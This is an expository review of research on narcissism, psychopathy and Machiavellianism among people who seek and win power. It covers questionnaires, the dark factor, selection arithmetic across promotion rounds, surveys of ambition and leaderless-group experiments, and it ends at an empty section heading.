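# Dark-triad personality traits among people who seek and win power

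## The three traits, their measurement, and two questions about power

The dark triad consists of three personality traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Narcissism is grandiosity, a sense of entitlement and a need for admiration. Psychopathy combines callousness and lack of remorse with impulsive or antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends. Psychologists who study the triad treat all three as traits that everyone has to some degree, and leave diagnosing personality disorders to clinicians.

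The idea that such people rise to power is old. Grijalva, Harms and colleagues (2015), in *Narcissism and Leadership*, quote Sigmund Freud, who wrote in 1921 that a leader may be "absolutely narcissistic, self-confident, and independent". *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people high in dark traits plausibly want power more, get it more easily and hold on to it longer, and that one of them could come to control a transformative AI system. It also reports the contrary view, that such people put others off too much to get far, and replies that the traits are often hard to spot. The essay is meant as a starting point for thinking about the problem, and much of what it asserts about power needs to be checked against evidence.

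Psychologists began grouping the three traits around the turn of the century. Separate lines of research had produced a questionnaire for each trait, and some psychologists suspected that all three measured the same thing in the general population. Paulhus and Williams (2002), in *The Dark Triad of personality*, tested this on 245 psychology students. The traits correlated at .25 to .50, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so they overlapped but were not identical. Of the Big Five, the broad dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, only low agreeableness went with all three traits. Narcissists and psychopaths, but not Machiavellians, were also outgoing, and only psychopaths reported unusually little anxiety. These differences matter for questions about power because confidence and calm may help a candidate in ways that callousness alone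 would not.

### The instruments and their blind spots

Most research on narcissism uses the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), in which respondents choose one statement from each of 40 pairs, such as "I like to be the center of attention" and "I prefer to blend in with the crowd". The NPI measures the confident, "grandiose" form of narcissism and largely misses the insecure, easily wounded form that clinicians also see. Some of its items directly concern leadership and dominance, as O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues point out in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior*. If a person scores as a narcissist partly by claiming to be a leader, some correlation between narcissism and leadership follows from the wording of the test. The Short Dark Triad, a 27-item questionnaire that covers all three traits, has the same problem. *Validation of Two Short Personality Inventories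 Using Self-Descriptions in Natural Language* gives "People see me as a natural leader" as a sample narcissism item.

Companies that test managers often use the Bold scale of the Hogan Development Survey, a commercial personality test. The publisher scatters the scale's 14 items, such as "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again", through a longer questionnaire so that their purpose is less obvious. This makes faking harder but also makes the score noisier. In the figures that Grijalva and colleagues used, the scale's reliability (how consistently its items measure the same thing) averages .67, against .87 for the NPI.

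The standard instrument for measuring psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist, which the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare developed in work with prisoners. A trained rater interviews the subject, reads their files and scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. Checking the interview against the files makes it harder for a charming subject to mislead the rater. But the method requires a cooperative subject and extensive records, and chief executives and heads of state rarely provide either. The checklist also gives weight to a history of antisocial conduct, so it can underrate people who do harm legally or without being caught. Researchers dispute whether that history is part of psychopathy at all.

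Self-report psychopathy scales are far cheaper to administer. Hare built the first widely used one from items that separated diagnosed psychopaths from other people, and later researchers validated it outside prisons. A typical statement, from the Short Dark Triad, is "Payback needs to be quick and nasty". Other psychopathy inventories measure different traits. One that O'Boyle and colleagues describe also contains items on social influence and on staying calm when others cannot. Scores on such a scale can correlate with leadership because bold people tend to lead, whether or not callous people do.

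The usual measure of Machiavellianism is the Mach-IV, 20 statements that Richard Christie and Florence Geis published in 1970, drawing on Machiavelli's own books. Respondents rate their agreement with claims such as "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there". A skilled manipulator has an obvious reason to disagree, which is to hide the trait. A deeper problem is that the Machiavellian is in theory a patient planner, yet high scorers in Paulhus and Williams's sample tended to be low in conscientiousness (−.34). This suggests that the scale picks out cynical, rather disorganised people as well as schemers. Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the dark triad*, cite work in which no existing Machiavellianism scale matched experts' description of the trait. If that is right, we can learn little about real Machiavellians from weak results on these scales.

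All these questionnaires depend on people being honest and knowing themselves. Paulhus and Williams gave their students a list of 90 people, events and things, a fifth of which did not exist, and asked how familiar each one was. Narcissists tended to claim more than they knew (a correlation of .17) and to overrate their intelligence compared with their IQ test results (.24). Machiavellians did neither. Narcissists may therefore describe their personality fairly well but their achievements badly, which is why Grijalva and colleagues excluded leaders' self-ratings from their main analysis. People with dark traits may also hide them, although the essay *What is malevolence?* cites several studies in which they showed at least partial insight.

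Powerful people seldom answer research questionnaires, so some researchers estimate narcissism from indirect signs, such as the size of a chief executive's photograph in the annual report or the ratio of the chief executive's pay to that of the next best-paid executive. Grijalva and colleagues warn that the same researchers often devise the measures of both narcissism and leadership, which can unintentionally bias the findings towards the result they expect.

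### Degrees, overlap and the dark factor

Scores on these instruments form a continuum, so a label such as "psychopath" depends on the chosen cut-off. North American researchers commonly use 30 points on the Psychopathy Checklist, although a person who scores 29 hardly differs from one who scores 30. The reported percentage of psychopaths in a profession can change considerably with the cut-off.

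The traits also overlap more than the first study suggested. Knitter and colleagues report a pooled correlation of .58 between Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and cite one analysis of several questionnaires in which the two shared nearly 80% of their variance (the spread of scores between people). The two are often hard to tell apart in the data, even though in theory psychopaths act on impulse and Machiavellians wait.

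One response is to look for what the traits have in common. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) treats them as expressions of a single disposition, the dark factor or D. A person high in D puts their own interests first at other people's expense and holds beliefs that justify doing so, such as that the world is a competitive jungle or that fools deserve what they get. Those interests can include money, status and the pleasure of feeling superior. D is modelled on the *g* factor in intelligence research, a general ability that shows up in many different tests. On this account, each dark trait combines D with features of its own. For example, psychopaths may scarcely notice the harm they do, while Machiavellians notice it but do not care, and sadists enjoy it.

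Sadism is the trait that researchers most often add to the original three, making a "dark tetrad". They add it because sadists have, in the words of the Paulhus Lab's *Dark Personalities* page, "an appetite for hurting others" on top of the callousness that all four traits share. A leader who is merely callous harms people when he benefits from it, so a change in incentives may stop him, but it would work less well on a sadist.

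The evidence for D is substantial but contested. In earlier studies of nine dark traits, Moshagen and his co-workers found that people largely kept their rank order on D over four years, and that the separate traits seldom improved predictions of behaviour once D was known. Knitter and colleagues object that the statistical model usually used to derive such a factor treats the traits as interchangeable samples from a larger pool, whereas Paulhus and Williams chose theirs for theoretical reasons. Applied to data on the triad, the model also gives odd results, such as items that are unrelated or negatively related to the factor they are supposed to measure. Using a wider set of traits partly answers these objections, though the nine were not chosen at random either. Knitter and colleagues accept that the three traits may have a common cause, and see callousness as a strong candidate. A single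 D score is also less useful for studying power because it would average out opposing effects. Narcissists' sociability, for example, could help them rise while psychopaths' recklessness holds them back.

### Reading a correlation and a meta-analysis

Most findings in this field are correlations of between 0 and .3. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of .1 small and one of .3 medium. Suppose that narcissism correlates .1 with rank in an organisation, and that both follow a bell curve. About 53% of people above the median in narcissism will also be above the median in rank, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At a correlation of .3, the figure is about 60%. Someone at the 84th percentile for narcissism would on average be at about the 54th percentile for rank if the correlation is .1, and the 62nd if it is .3. Neither correlation is strong enough to predict an individual's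 career, although a small advantage can grow when it recurs at every promotion.

A study with a hundred participants cannot reliably distinguish a correlation of .1 from zero. A meta-analysis pools many studies to get a steadier estimate. Grijalva and colleagues, for example, searched databases and conference programmes, and asked researchers for unpublished results because journals tend to favour positive findings. From 157 promising studies, they kept 54 separate samples that met their criteria. They averaged the correlations, giving larger samples more weight. The average correlation with being picked out as a leader was .12, based on 18 samples with 3,131 people.

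They also corrected for measurement error. Noise in either measure pulls a correlation towards zero, and the standard remedy divides the observed value by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

ρ = r / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

With reliabilities of .87 for the NPI and .61 for peer ratings, an observed correlation of .12 becomes .12 / √(.87 × .61), or about .16, which matches the reported corrected average. The corrected figure (ρ) estimates how strongly narcissism itself goes with being picked out. The uncorrected figure is closer to what an employer would see with only a questionnaire and some colleagues' opinions. Neither correction nor averaging can fix a fault that most of the original studies share. For example, if they all measured students in one-hour discussions, the pooled result describes only that situation.

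### Who gets power, and what power does

A correlation between dark traits and high office can arise in two ways. People with these traits may gain power more often than others (selection), or holding power may make people more callous, entitled or manipulative (an effect of power).

Suppose all ten directors of a company score in the most callous tenth of the population, when chance would put about one such person on the board. They may already have been callous at twenty-five, and the firm promoted them over gentler colleagues. They may have been unremarkable at twenty-five, and decades of giving orders hardened them. Or the board may have begun as a mixture, and the kinder directors resigned or lost their seats. A psychologist who tests the board today would get the same ten scores in each case. Testing the staff as well would not settle the question, because in all three cases the directors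 would probably be more callous than the people below them. Screening candidates for callousness would help in the first case but not in the second, because those directors were not unusually callous when they were candidates.

To study selection, researchers can measure people before they have any power, at school or on entering a profession, and see who rises. Power gained later cannot have caused the earlier scores, but something else could have caused both. Men in Paulhus and Williams's sample scored higher than women on all three traits, most of all on psychopathy, and men have long held most senior posts. A study that ignored sex could therefore find a link between psychopathy and promotion even if psychopathy had no effect on who was promoted. Following people over time is also slow, and very few of those tested at eighteen will run anything large. If the researchers test everyone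 again years later, they can also see whether those who gained power changed more than those who did not.

To study the effect of power, researchers need people who received it without competing for it. In a laboratory, an experimenter can assign the roles of manager and subordinate by lot. The two groups then start out alike on average, and a later difference comes from the role. But half an hour of authority over a stranger's pay is far less power than ten years in command of an army. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes gain more power by lottery or inheritance, but an heir grows up expecting to rule, and his upbringing may have shaped him before the power did.

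### Seeking, winning and keeping

Selection has three steps: a person has to seek power or at least accept it, win it against rivals, and then keep it. A trait can help at one step and hurt at another. Grandiosity might lead someone to seek a post that a more modest colleague would feel unqualified for, but later turn the whole office against him. The essay *What is malevolence?* describes it as somewhat reassuring that callousness tends to come with impulsiveness, since reckless people seem badly placed to gain or keep power.

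Research on leadership covers these steps unevenly. Its two standard outcomes are emergence and effectiveness. Leadership emergence, in the definition Grijalva and colleagues adopt, is the degree to which others see someone as a leader, usually when they know little about that person's performance. Researchers often measure it by giving a group of strangers a task without appointing a leader, then asking them who led. This is relevant to winning power, though impressing a group of students is a much smaller achievement than becoming a government minister. Leadership effectiveness is how well a leader guides a group towards its goals. Researchers judge it from ratings by superiors, colleagues and subordinates, or from results such as a firm's performance.

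Effectiveness is different from keeping power, though the two are easy to confuse. A good manager can lose her job in a merger, and a ruler who has ruined his country can stay in office for decades by imprisoning his rivals.

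## How small advantages at each step add up at the top

A trait that makes little difference to any one promotion can still be common at the top of a large organisation, because so few of the people who start out get that far. The more strongly the trait correlates with whatever determines who advances, and the smaller the fraction who advance, the more common it becomes. Plant and animal breeders, who also select a few individuals from a large population, worked out how to calculate this effect.

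Suppose an organisation ranks everyone on some quality, such as how much they impress their colleagues, and takes the top fraction *p*. A trait, say narcissism, has a correlation *r* with that quality. If both follow a bell curve, the average narcissism of the chosen group exceeds the population average by

shift = r × φ(z) / p

The shift is measured in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit of spread. On a bell curve, someone one SD above the mean ranks above 84% of people, and someone two SD above ranks above about 98%. A fraction *p* of people score above the cut-off *z*, which is also in SD. The height of the standard bell curve at *z* is φ(z) = e^(−z²/2) / √(2π).

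The term φ(z)/*p* is the average score of the chosen group on the quality that got them chosen. Adding up the scores of everyone above the cut-off, weighted by how common each score is, gives φ(z), and dividing by *p* turns that sum into an average. Breeders call this average the selection intensity. Walsh (2023), in the genetics lecture notes *Short-Term Selection Response*, gives it as 0.80 when the top half goes through, 1.76 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. Multiplying it by *r* gives the shift in the trait, because people one SD above average on the quality are on average *r* SD above average on the trait.

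### One round of selection

In the meta-analysis by Grijalva and colleagues, the corrected correlation between narcissism and being picked out as a leader is .16. For psychopathy, researchers find a correlation closer to .07. The table applies the formula to both correlations. In the general population, 2.3% of people score more than two standard deviations above the mean.

| Correlation | Fraction selected | Shift in the average | Share above +2 SD |
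|---|---|---|---|
| .07 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.24 SD | 4% |
| .07 | 1 in a million | 0.35 SD | 5% |
| .16 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.54 SD | 7% |
| .16 | 1 in a million | 0.79 SD | 11% |

With a correlation of .16 and one place for every 1,000 people, very narcissistic people are three times as common among the winners as in the population. But 93% of the winners are not in that group, and about three in ten are less narcissistic than the average person. A very narcissistic person still has only about a 3 in 1,000 chance of winning, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the population overall.

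The shift grows more slowly as selection gets stricter. Selecting one person in 100 million instead of one in a million raises it only from 0.79 to about 0.92 SD, so the strength of the correlation usually matters more than the country's population.

The formula can also be used to check larger claims. *How many politicians are psychopaths?*, an essay in the newsletter The Garden of Forking Paths, puts psychopaths in positions of leadership at four to a hundred times their normal share. It attributes a figure near twenty-five times to "some of the best studies" but does not identify them. If "psychopath" means the most psychopathic 1% of the population, a correlation of .07 would roughly double their share among the top one in 1,000. Multiplying their share by twenty-five would require a correlation of about .5, far above the figures in the table. Either the correlations badly understate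 what happens in real careers or the essay's figure is too high.

### Several rounds

Few people reach the top in one step. A politician may have to win a nomination, then a seat, then a ministry. Suppose there are three such rounds and each takes the top tenth of those who remain, so that one person in 1,000 survives all three. If narcissism correlates .16 with success in each round, and the other factors that decide the outcome are independent from round to round, the first round raises the survivors' average narcissism by 0.28 SD. All three rounds together raise it by about 0.82 SD, slightly less than three times 0.28, because narcissism varies slightly less among the survivors of each round than among the people who entered it.

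That is one and a half times the 0.54 SD from a single round with the same number of winners. Someone can win one contest through luck or a weak field, but that luck doesn't carry over to the next, whereas candidates bring the same personality traits to every contest. Splitting the process into more rounds increases the effect. Ten rounds that each pass the better half also leave about one person in 1,000, but shift the average by about 1.2 SD.

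Some rounds of selection can eliminate more people than others. The Garden of Forking Paths essay argues that most people are eliminated in the first round because they never seek power. If only one person in fifty would seriously consider standing for office, and narcissism correlated .16 with that willingness, candidates would already average 0.39 SD above the population mean in narcissism before any voter had judged them.

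In 1996 Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich simulated this kind of accumulation for sex differences in promotion. They modelled an eight-level company and found that a slight bias towards men in ratings could produce a large imbalance at the top. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the simulation and found that the result depends on strong assumptions. The imbalance takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to develop, and the gap in ratings has to stay constant throughout. Personality is fairly stable over a career, but the advantage it gives may vary, since a manner that impresses one boss can irritate the next.

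### Where the assumptions may fail

The 0.82 SD figure depends on the rounds being independent apart from the trait. If every round instead rewards the same stable quality, such as a commanding voice, the people who pass the first round are also the most likely to pass the second. Three rounds that rank people identically are equivalent to one round that selects the top thousandth, and the shift falls back to 0.54 SD. Real careers probably lie between these two cases.

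The correlation may not hold for high office. Most of the data behind the .16 come from undergraduates in group exercises. Among the working adults in the same meta-analysis, the correlation was .12, which would reduce the one-in-1,000 shift from 0.54 to 0.40 SD. We can't learn much from either group about how generals choose a junta leader or a party chooses its presidential candidate.

The .16 figure corrects for errors in people's judgments as well as in the questionnaire. When a promotion depends on one manager's opinion, that manager's errors affect the outcome, so the appropriate figure corrects only for the questionnaire, which gives .12 / √.87, or about .13. In an election with millions of voters, individual errors tend to cancel out, so .16 is more reasonable.

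The formula also assumes that narcissism and leadership are related in a straight line all the way up. Of the 3,131 people behind the .16 correlation, about three would belong to the top thousandth in leadership and almost certainly none to the top millionth, so the figures for extreme selection are extrapolations. If people in the top tenth were more narcissistic than average, but narcissism didn't rise any further within that tenth, the shift would stop at 0.28 SD, however few places there were.

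The relation could also curve upwards. In a later version of the promotion simulation, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) found that men came to dominate the top to a similar degree whether raters gave them a bonus or their scores varied more than women's. A trait that makes people take risks could have the same effect by making their results vary more. If a group's results were no better on average than other people's but had a 10% larger spread, about 2.5 per 1,000 of its members would clear a cut-off that one ordinary person in 1,000 clears. At a one-in-a-million cut-off, they would be nearly eight times as likely as others to succeed. Many of them would also fail badly, and a correlation that averages the successes and failures would be zero.

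A later round may also select against the trait. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke told The Garden of Forking Paths that members of Congress with more psychopathic traits become less effective as they rise in its hierarchy. If such people also lose their posts more often, the last round would undo some of the earlier selection. In the three-round example, a final round with a correlation of −.16 would leave the survivors just under 0.3 SD above average, and a correlation of about −.33 would cancel the effect of the first two rounds.

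### Skill or ruthlessness

Real contests reward several qualities at once, which can make unrelated qualities look related among the winners. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 100 are highly skilled and 100 are highly ruthless. The two qualities are unrelated, so ten people have both. If either one is enough to win power, 190 people win it. More than half of these winners are ruthless, compared with a tenth of the population. Only one in ten of the skilled winners is ruthless, but all 90 unskilled winners are, because they could not have won otherwise.

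A researcher who studied only the winners would find a strong negative relation between skill and ruthlessness. She might conclude that ruthlessness makes people bad at their jobs, although the two are unrelated in the population. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1946 using the example of hospital patients. It may distort any study that compares leaders only with other leaders.

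The artefact can be small, though. It is extreme in this example because only skill and ruthlessness affect who wins. Suppose instead that success correlates .4 with skill and .16 with ruthlessness, and that luck and other qualities account for the rest. Among the top one in 1,000, the correlation between skill and ruthlessness would then be only about −.07. A much stronger negative correlation among real leaders would need some further explanation.

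Skill appears to matter in at least one democracy. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2016) compared Swedish municipal politicians with the whole population and found that the politicians were on average significantly smarter and better leaders. This does not rule out some selection for ruthlessness too. But if skill and ruthlessness are unrelated, people who win through skill alone will be no more likely to be ruthless than anyone else. The more posts they fill, the closer the share of ruthless office-holders will be to the share in the population.

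### Causes and companions of success

A trait can be common among the powerful because it helps people rise, or because it tends to occur together with something else that does. Narcissists, for example, are often extraverted, meaning outgoing and assertive. Grijalva and colleagues put the corrected correlation between narcissism and extraversion at .55, and took from earlier research a correlation of .33 between extraversion and emerging as a leader. If narcissists emerged as leaders only because they were extraverted, narcissism and emergence should correlate at about .55 × .33, or .18. The observed figure was .16. Estimating the effect of narcissism among people who are equally extraverted gives

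(.16 − .55 × .33) / (1 − .55²) = −.03

which is close to zero. On this evidence, narcissism is a companion of success in such groups, and extraversion is the likelier cause. The line between them is blurred, because assertiveness is arguably part of grandiose narcissism itself.

The selection formula works the same way whether narcissism itself helps people win promotion or only accompanies another trait that does, because *r* is the whole correlation, whatever produces it. If the correlation is the same, a company that promotes people purely for being outgoing will end up with as many narcissists at the top as one that rewards narcissism directly.

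Selection can even increase a trait that the selectors dislike. Walsh (2018), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, gives a hypothetical example based on estimates of how oil content, protein content and yield vary together in soybeans. The selected plants have less oil, more protein and a higher yield than the original stock. From these differences, he calculates the direct selection on each trait and finds that it acted against protein. Protein rose anyway because it is correlated with yield, which selection strongly favoured.

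Voters could produce the same result. Suppose every voter likes boldness and dislikes callousness, but gives boldness five times as much weight. If the two traits correlate above .2 among potential candidates, the winners will still be more callous than average.

The distinction matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. If narcissists rise only because they talk more in meetings, a firm that judges its managers on written plans and results should promote fewer of them. But the same reform might not reduce their advantage if they rise by claiming credit for other people's work, since credit for results is easy to steal.

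## Who wants power: surveys of ambition and career choice

Of the three dark traits, narcissism has the best-supported link to wanting power. Machiavellianism is also linked to ambition, although fewer studies have tested this and the strength of the link depends heavily on the questionnaire. Psychopathy as a whole has no consistent link, but bold people tend to want respect and influence, and some psychopathy scales count boldness as part of the trait. Nearly all of this evidence comes from surveys in which people describe both their own personality and their ambitions.

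### Motivation to lead

Psychologists call the wish to take on leadership roles *motivation to lead* and distinguish three reasons for it. Some people enjoy leading and think of themselves as leaders (affective-identity motivation). Others feel a duty to lead when asked (social-normative motivation). Still others are willing to lead even when the drawbacks for them outweigh the benefits (non-calculative motivation).

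Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, surveyed 750 university students in Singapore about their career plans and, two months later, about their personality. They measured intention to lead with statements such as "I plan to become a general leader or manager in the near future". This intention correlated .27 with narcissism, .17 with Machiavellianism and −.02 with psychopathy.

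In the meta-analysis by Grijalva and colleagues, extraversion accounted for the whole link between narcissism and being picked out as a leader. It does not account for the link with wanting to lead. Extraversion correlated .43 with the students' intentions but only .16 with their narcissism, so the estimated effect of narcissism among equally extraverted students is

(.27 − .16 × .43) / (1 − .16²) = .21

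Kennedy and colleagues got almost the same figure (.20) after also adjusting for the rest of the Big Five, the other two dark traits, age and gender, so sociability doesn't fully explain why narcissists want to lead. The difference from Grijalva's result is probably due in part to the questionnaire. The Singapore students answered a four-item narcissism scale with statements like "I tend to want others to admire me", which are closer to a craving for attention than to the outgoing confidence that the NPI measures.

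The psychopathy scale had a reliability of only .60, but this cannot explain the near-zero correlation. Correcting for measurement error only changes it from −.02 to −.03.

Students high in any of the three traits tended to be less willing to lead when it would leave them worse off, with correlations of −.31 for narcissism, −.26 for Machiavellianism and −.22 for psychopathy. That willingness was almost unrelated to the intention to lead (.06). People willing to make sacrifices to lead are therefore no more likely than others to put themselves forward, and Kennedy and colleagues advise organisations to actively recruit them.

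An earlier meta-analysis cited in the Singapore study found a correlation of .51 between narcissism and enjoying leadership. The Singapore study itself found .24, or about .31 after correction for measurement error. If most of the studies in the meta-analysis used the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, its leadership items may explain part of the gap.

### Respect and control

Someone can want to lead in order to be looked up to, without much wanting control over other people. Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, distinguish power (control over resources) from dominance (which works through coercion) and status (respect that others give freely). They asked two groups of American adults, 281 and 310 people, how much they agreed with statements such as "Having the respect of others is essential to me".

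People high in each of the three traits wanted more status. After adjustment for the desire to be liked, the test statistics in the first group correspond to correlations of about .43 for narcissism, .24 for psychopathy and .16 for Machiavellianism. In the second group, the correlation for Machiavellianism was about .48, slightly above narcissism at .45. Instead of the Mach-IV, that group completed a newer inventory that counts confidence as part of Machiavellianism and includes the statement "People look to me to get the job done". So whether Machiavellians are ambitious depends a good deal on whether the test defines them as self-assured.

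The second questionnaire also divided each trait into parts. The confident parts, such as boldness in psychopathy and the pursuit of admiration in narcissism, had correlations of .30 to .49 with wanting status. The hostile and callous parts correlated with it more weakly, at .15 to .25. Impulsiveness and careful planning were almost unrelated to wanting status.

A desire for respect can lead to a career in surgery or music as easily as one in politics. Mahadevan and Jordan cite other research in which people with dark traits also reported wanting power, dominance and leadership, so they probably want status in addition to these.

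### Choice of career

The largest body of data concerns careers, which are a rougher guide to ambition. *Aversive Personality and RIASEC Dimensions* (de Hesselle, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2026) measured D, the proposed common core of the dark traits, in six samples with 8,409 people from Germany, the United States and Denmark. It related D to the psychologist John Holland's six types of work: realistic (practical jobs), investigative, artistic, social (such as teaching and nursing), enterprising (such as management and sales) and conventional (work governed by rules). Some of the data were stated interests, but for Denmark the researchers could also look up people's actual jobs in official registers.

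People high in D avoided social jobs, with correlations from −.21 to −.50, and to a lesser extent artistic ones (−.12 to −.31). This makes them slightly more common in all other jobs. If a fifth of all workers had social jobs and averaged half a standard deviation below the population in D, the remaining four-fifths, from company heads to lorry drivers, would average about an eighth of a standard deviation above it.

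The results for enterprising work were inconsistent. Germans high in D, a general readiness to put oneself first at others' expense, were more interested in it, Americans high in D were not, and the Danish occupational data were mixed. In the University of Copenhagen's *Dark personality levels relate to people's job interests and chosen careers* (2026), de Hesselle suggests that culture explains the difference. Culture may explain it, but three countries are too few to separate culture from other differences between the samples. The category is also an imprecise measure of ambition, because it includes both a shop's sales staff and its chief executive. On this evidence, D does not reliably draw people towards management.

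A single D score may also combine traits that go with opposite career preferences. *Niche-specialization at work* describes two surveys, of 424 and 274 people, which broadly confirmed that narcissists like artistic, social and enterprising careers, psychopaths prefer practical ones, and Machiavellians want to avoid caring for others. Narcissists thus appear drawn to the jobs that people high in D avoid, perhaps because teaching and performing give them an audience.

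In a 2026 article in *Personality and Individual Differences*, Du and colleagues used narrower categories for both dark traits and career interests. They measured seven components of the triad, such as meanness, boldness and narcissistic rivalry, in 609 undergraduates. Two weeks later they asked the same students about eight areas of interest, including Influence, which covers leading and persuading others in business, politics and law. They then ran a network analysis, which links two variables if they remain correlated after accounting for all the others. Influence was the main bridge between the dark traits and the career interests.

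That result is more consistent than the enterprising results with a link between dark traits and wanting power, probably because Influence leaves out much ordinary commercial work. But a bridge score adds up a variable's links with all seven parts of the triad, so one strong link can produce the same score as several weak ones. The status findings suggest that boldness and the pursuit of admiration matter most. But bold people may not be drawn to power in particular. In a thesis at Emory University, Madeline Nagel surveyed 426 adults online and found that boldness went with greater interest in all six of Holland's types of work, so bold people may be more interested in most things, or more willing to say they are.

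### Ambition under self-doubt

How sure people are of themselves may affect how much they want to lead. The conference paper *Leadership and the dark triad* (Guillén Ramo, Jacquart and Hogg, 2018) reported three experiments, with 141, 238 and 602 participants, on self-uncertainty, a distressing doubt about oneself. Participants high in the dark triad reacted to it with more hostility towards others, which in turn raised their motivation to lead.

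The same researchers later reported four studies, with 2,641, 421, 513 and 400 participants, that support a different account (*To Lead, or to Follow?*, Guillén, Jacquart and Hogg, 2023). Self-doubt reduced the wish to lead among people who scored low on the triad. High scorers wanted to lead more than others did to begin with, and self-doubt did not change their ambition. Both accounts could be true if hostility raised high scorers' ambition by as much as doubt lowered it. But if hostility were a powerful motive, self-doubt should have made these people more eager to lead. The later account is also based on about four times as many participants, and one of its studies used group decision tasks instead of people's descriptions of themselves.

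*The 'dark triad' and populism's perfect storm*, an article from Esade, the business school where Guillén teaches, argues that crises therefore help such people to power. This is arithmetically plausible. If a tenth of the population were high in the triad, and half of them volunteered to lead compared with a fifth of everyone else, high scorers would make up 22% of the volunteers. If self-doubt then halved the number of other volunteers, the high scorers' share would rise to 36% without any of them becoming more ambitious. But the experiments are weak evidence about national crises, because their participants were unsure of themselves, and a citizen can live through a war or a bank collapse without such doubt. The studies also combined the three traits, so they cannot show which one keeps people ambitious.

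### Who answers the advertisement

Surveys of ambition are particularly unreliable for narcissists, who tend to exaggerate. A narcissistic student may say they plan to run a company because it sounds impressive, but never apply for a job that could lead there. A Machiavellian may have such a plan and not disclose it. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by offering people a role and seeing who volunteers.

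In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, college men played guards and prisoners in a mock jail, and some of the guards became cruel. Philip Zimbardo, who led the experiment, blamed the situation. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, suspected that the wording of his newspaper advertisement, which asked for volunteers for a "psychological study of prison life", had attracted unusual people. They recruited some students with nearly the same text and others with a version that left out the words about prison life. Volunteers for the prison study scored higher on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and also on aggressiveness and authoritarianism.

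According to a book passage quoted on Warren Ellis's blog, the researchers raised the daily pay from $15 to $70 to match inflation and ran the two versions of the advertisement in different college towns. If so, differences between the towns could explain some of the difference in personality. The advertisement also did not promise anyone power. A volunteer for a prison study might end up as a prisoner, so the result may reflect curiosity about a harsh setting more than a wish to command.

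Even so, the study shows how people with dark traits could collect in a role before anyone promotes them. McFarland and Carnahan argued in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (2009), a later reply to Zimbardo and his colleague Craig Haney, that experiments on the power of situations neglect both who volunteers and whom others choose. According to a digest in The Psychologist, they had earlier suggested that like-minded volunteers weaken one another's restraint. If so, a prison or police force that attracts such people could behave worse than any one recruit's personality would suggest.

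### Running for office

Political scientists call the first wish to stand for election *nascent ambition*. In *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition* (Peterson and Palmer, 2019), survey respondents high in Machiavellianism had more of this ambition than others, liked the idea of campaigning more, and were more likely to expect to win. Narcissists felt qualified for office and had thought about running. Feeling qualified could matter a great deal, since capable people who doubt their qualifications may never stand.

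Few people who think about running for office ever do so. *Do we only have narcissists to choose from?*, an article in *Electoral Studies*, goes further than most of this research by examining candidacy itself. It used a large, nationally representative American sample rather than students, and found that narcissists were more likely than others both to be interested in political office and to have run for it. This is the most direct evidence that narcissism affects who seeks power. However, the study measured narcissism with a single question asking people whether they are narcissists, and those who say yes may be unusually frank as well as unusually narcissistic. Months of campaigning could also make a person more self-important, so it is uncertain whether the narcissism came before the candidacy.

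How narcissistic candidates are on average depends heavily on how closely intentions to stand for office predict standing. Suppose that one person in fifty stands. If narcissism correlated with standing as strongly as it did with the Singapore students' intentions (.27), candidates would average 0.65 standard deviations above the population in narcissism. If intentions correlated only .5 with standing, and narcissism affected candidacy only through intentions, narcissism would correlate about .14 with standing, and candidates would average about 0.33 standard deviations above the population.

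## Narcissism: who emerges as leader and who leads well

Groups of strangers pick narcissists as leaders slightly more often than they pick other people. Once in charge, narcissists get about the same ratings from their superiors as other leaders, although they rate themselves much higher. Both findings come mainly from short group exercises and company appraisals. Researchers know less about chief executives, who rarely fill in personality questionnaires.

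### Leaderless groups

Narcissists say in surveys that they want to lead, but other people still have to accept them as leaders. In three experiments, Brunell, Gentry and colleagues (*Leader Emergence*, 2008) tested whether people do, each time using groups of four strangers with no appointed leader.

In one experiment, 432 psychology students worked in groups of four to choose a director for the student union. Each member argued for a different candidate, but the group had to agree on one. The students had already completed the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI), and the researchers left three items about leadership out of the total score, which made it less likely that the test's wording would create a correlation with leadership. After the discussion, the students rated how far each member had led the group. Narcissism correlated .16 with the ratings students received from the others,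 .25 with the ratings they gave themselves and .30 with how much they had wanted to lead. However, more narcissistic students were no better than the others at getting their candidate chosen.

In another experiment, 408 students imagined being shipwrecked and ranked 15 salvaged items by importance for survival, first alone and then as a group. Narcissists again wanted to lead (.37), but narcissism was only weakly linked to how the other members rated them as leaders (.08). That link was distinguishable from zero only after the researchers adjusted for sex and self-esteem. They compared the rankings with those of an instructor from a Norwegian military survival school. The rankings narcissists made alone were no better or worse than other people's, so any advantage they had in the discussion did not come from knowing more.

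The remaining experiment involved 153 working managers with an average age of 44 and about 11 years of managerial experience. They acted as a school board deciding how to spend a large donation, while two observers with about 20 hours of training rated them. Narcissism correlated .20 with the observers' ratings, so training did not stop observers from seeing narcissists as leaders. But the observers may have been accurate. The lowest score on their scale meant making no attempt to lead the group, and the highest meant controlling every aspect of its decision, so a domineering person would deserve a high score even if the decision was bad.

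### First impressions and later ones

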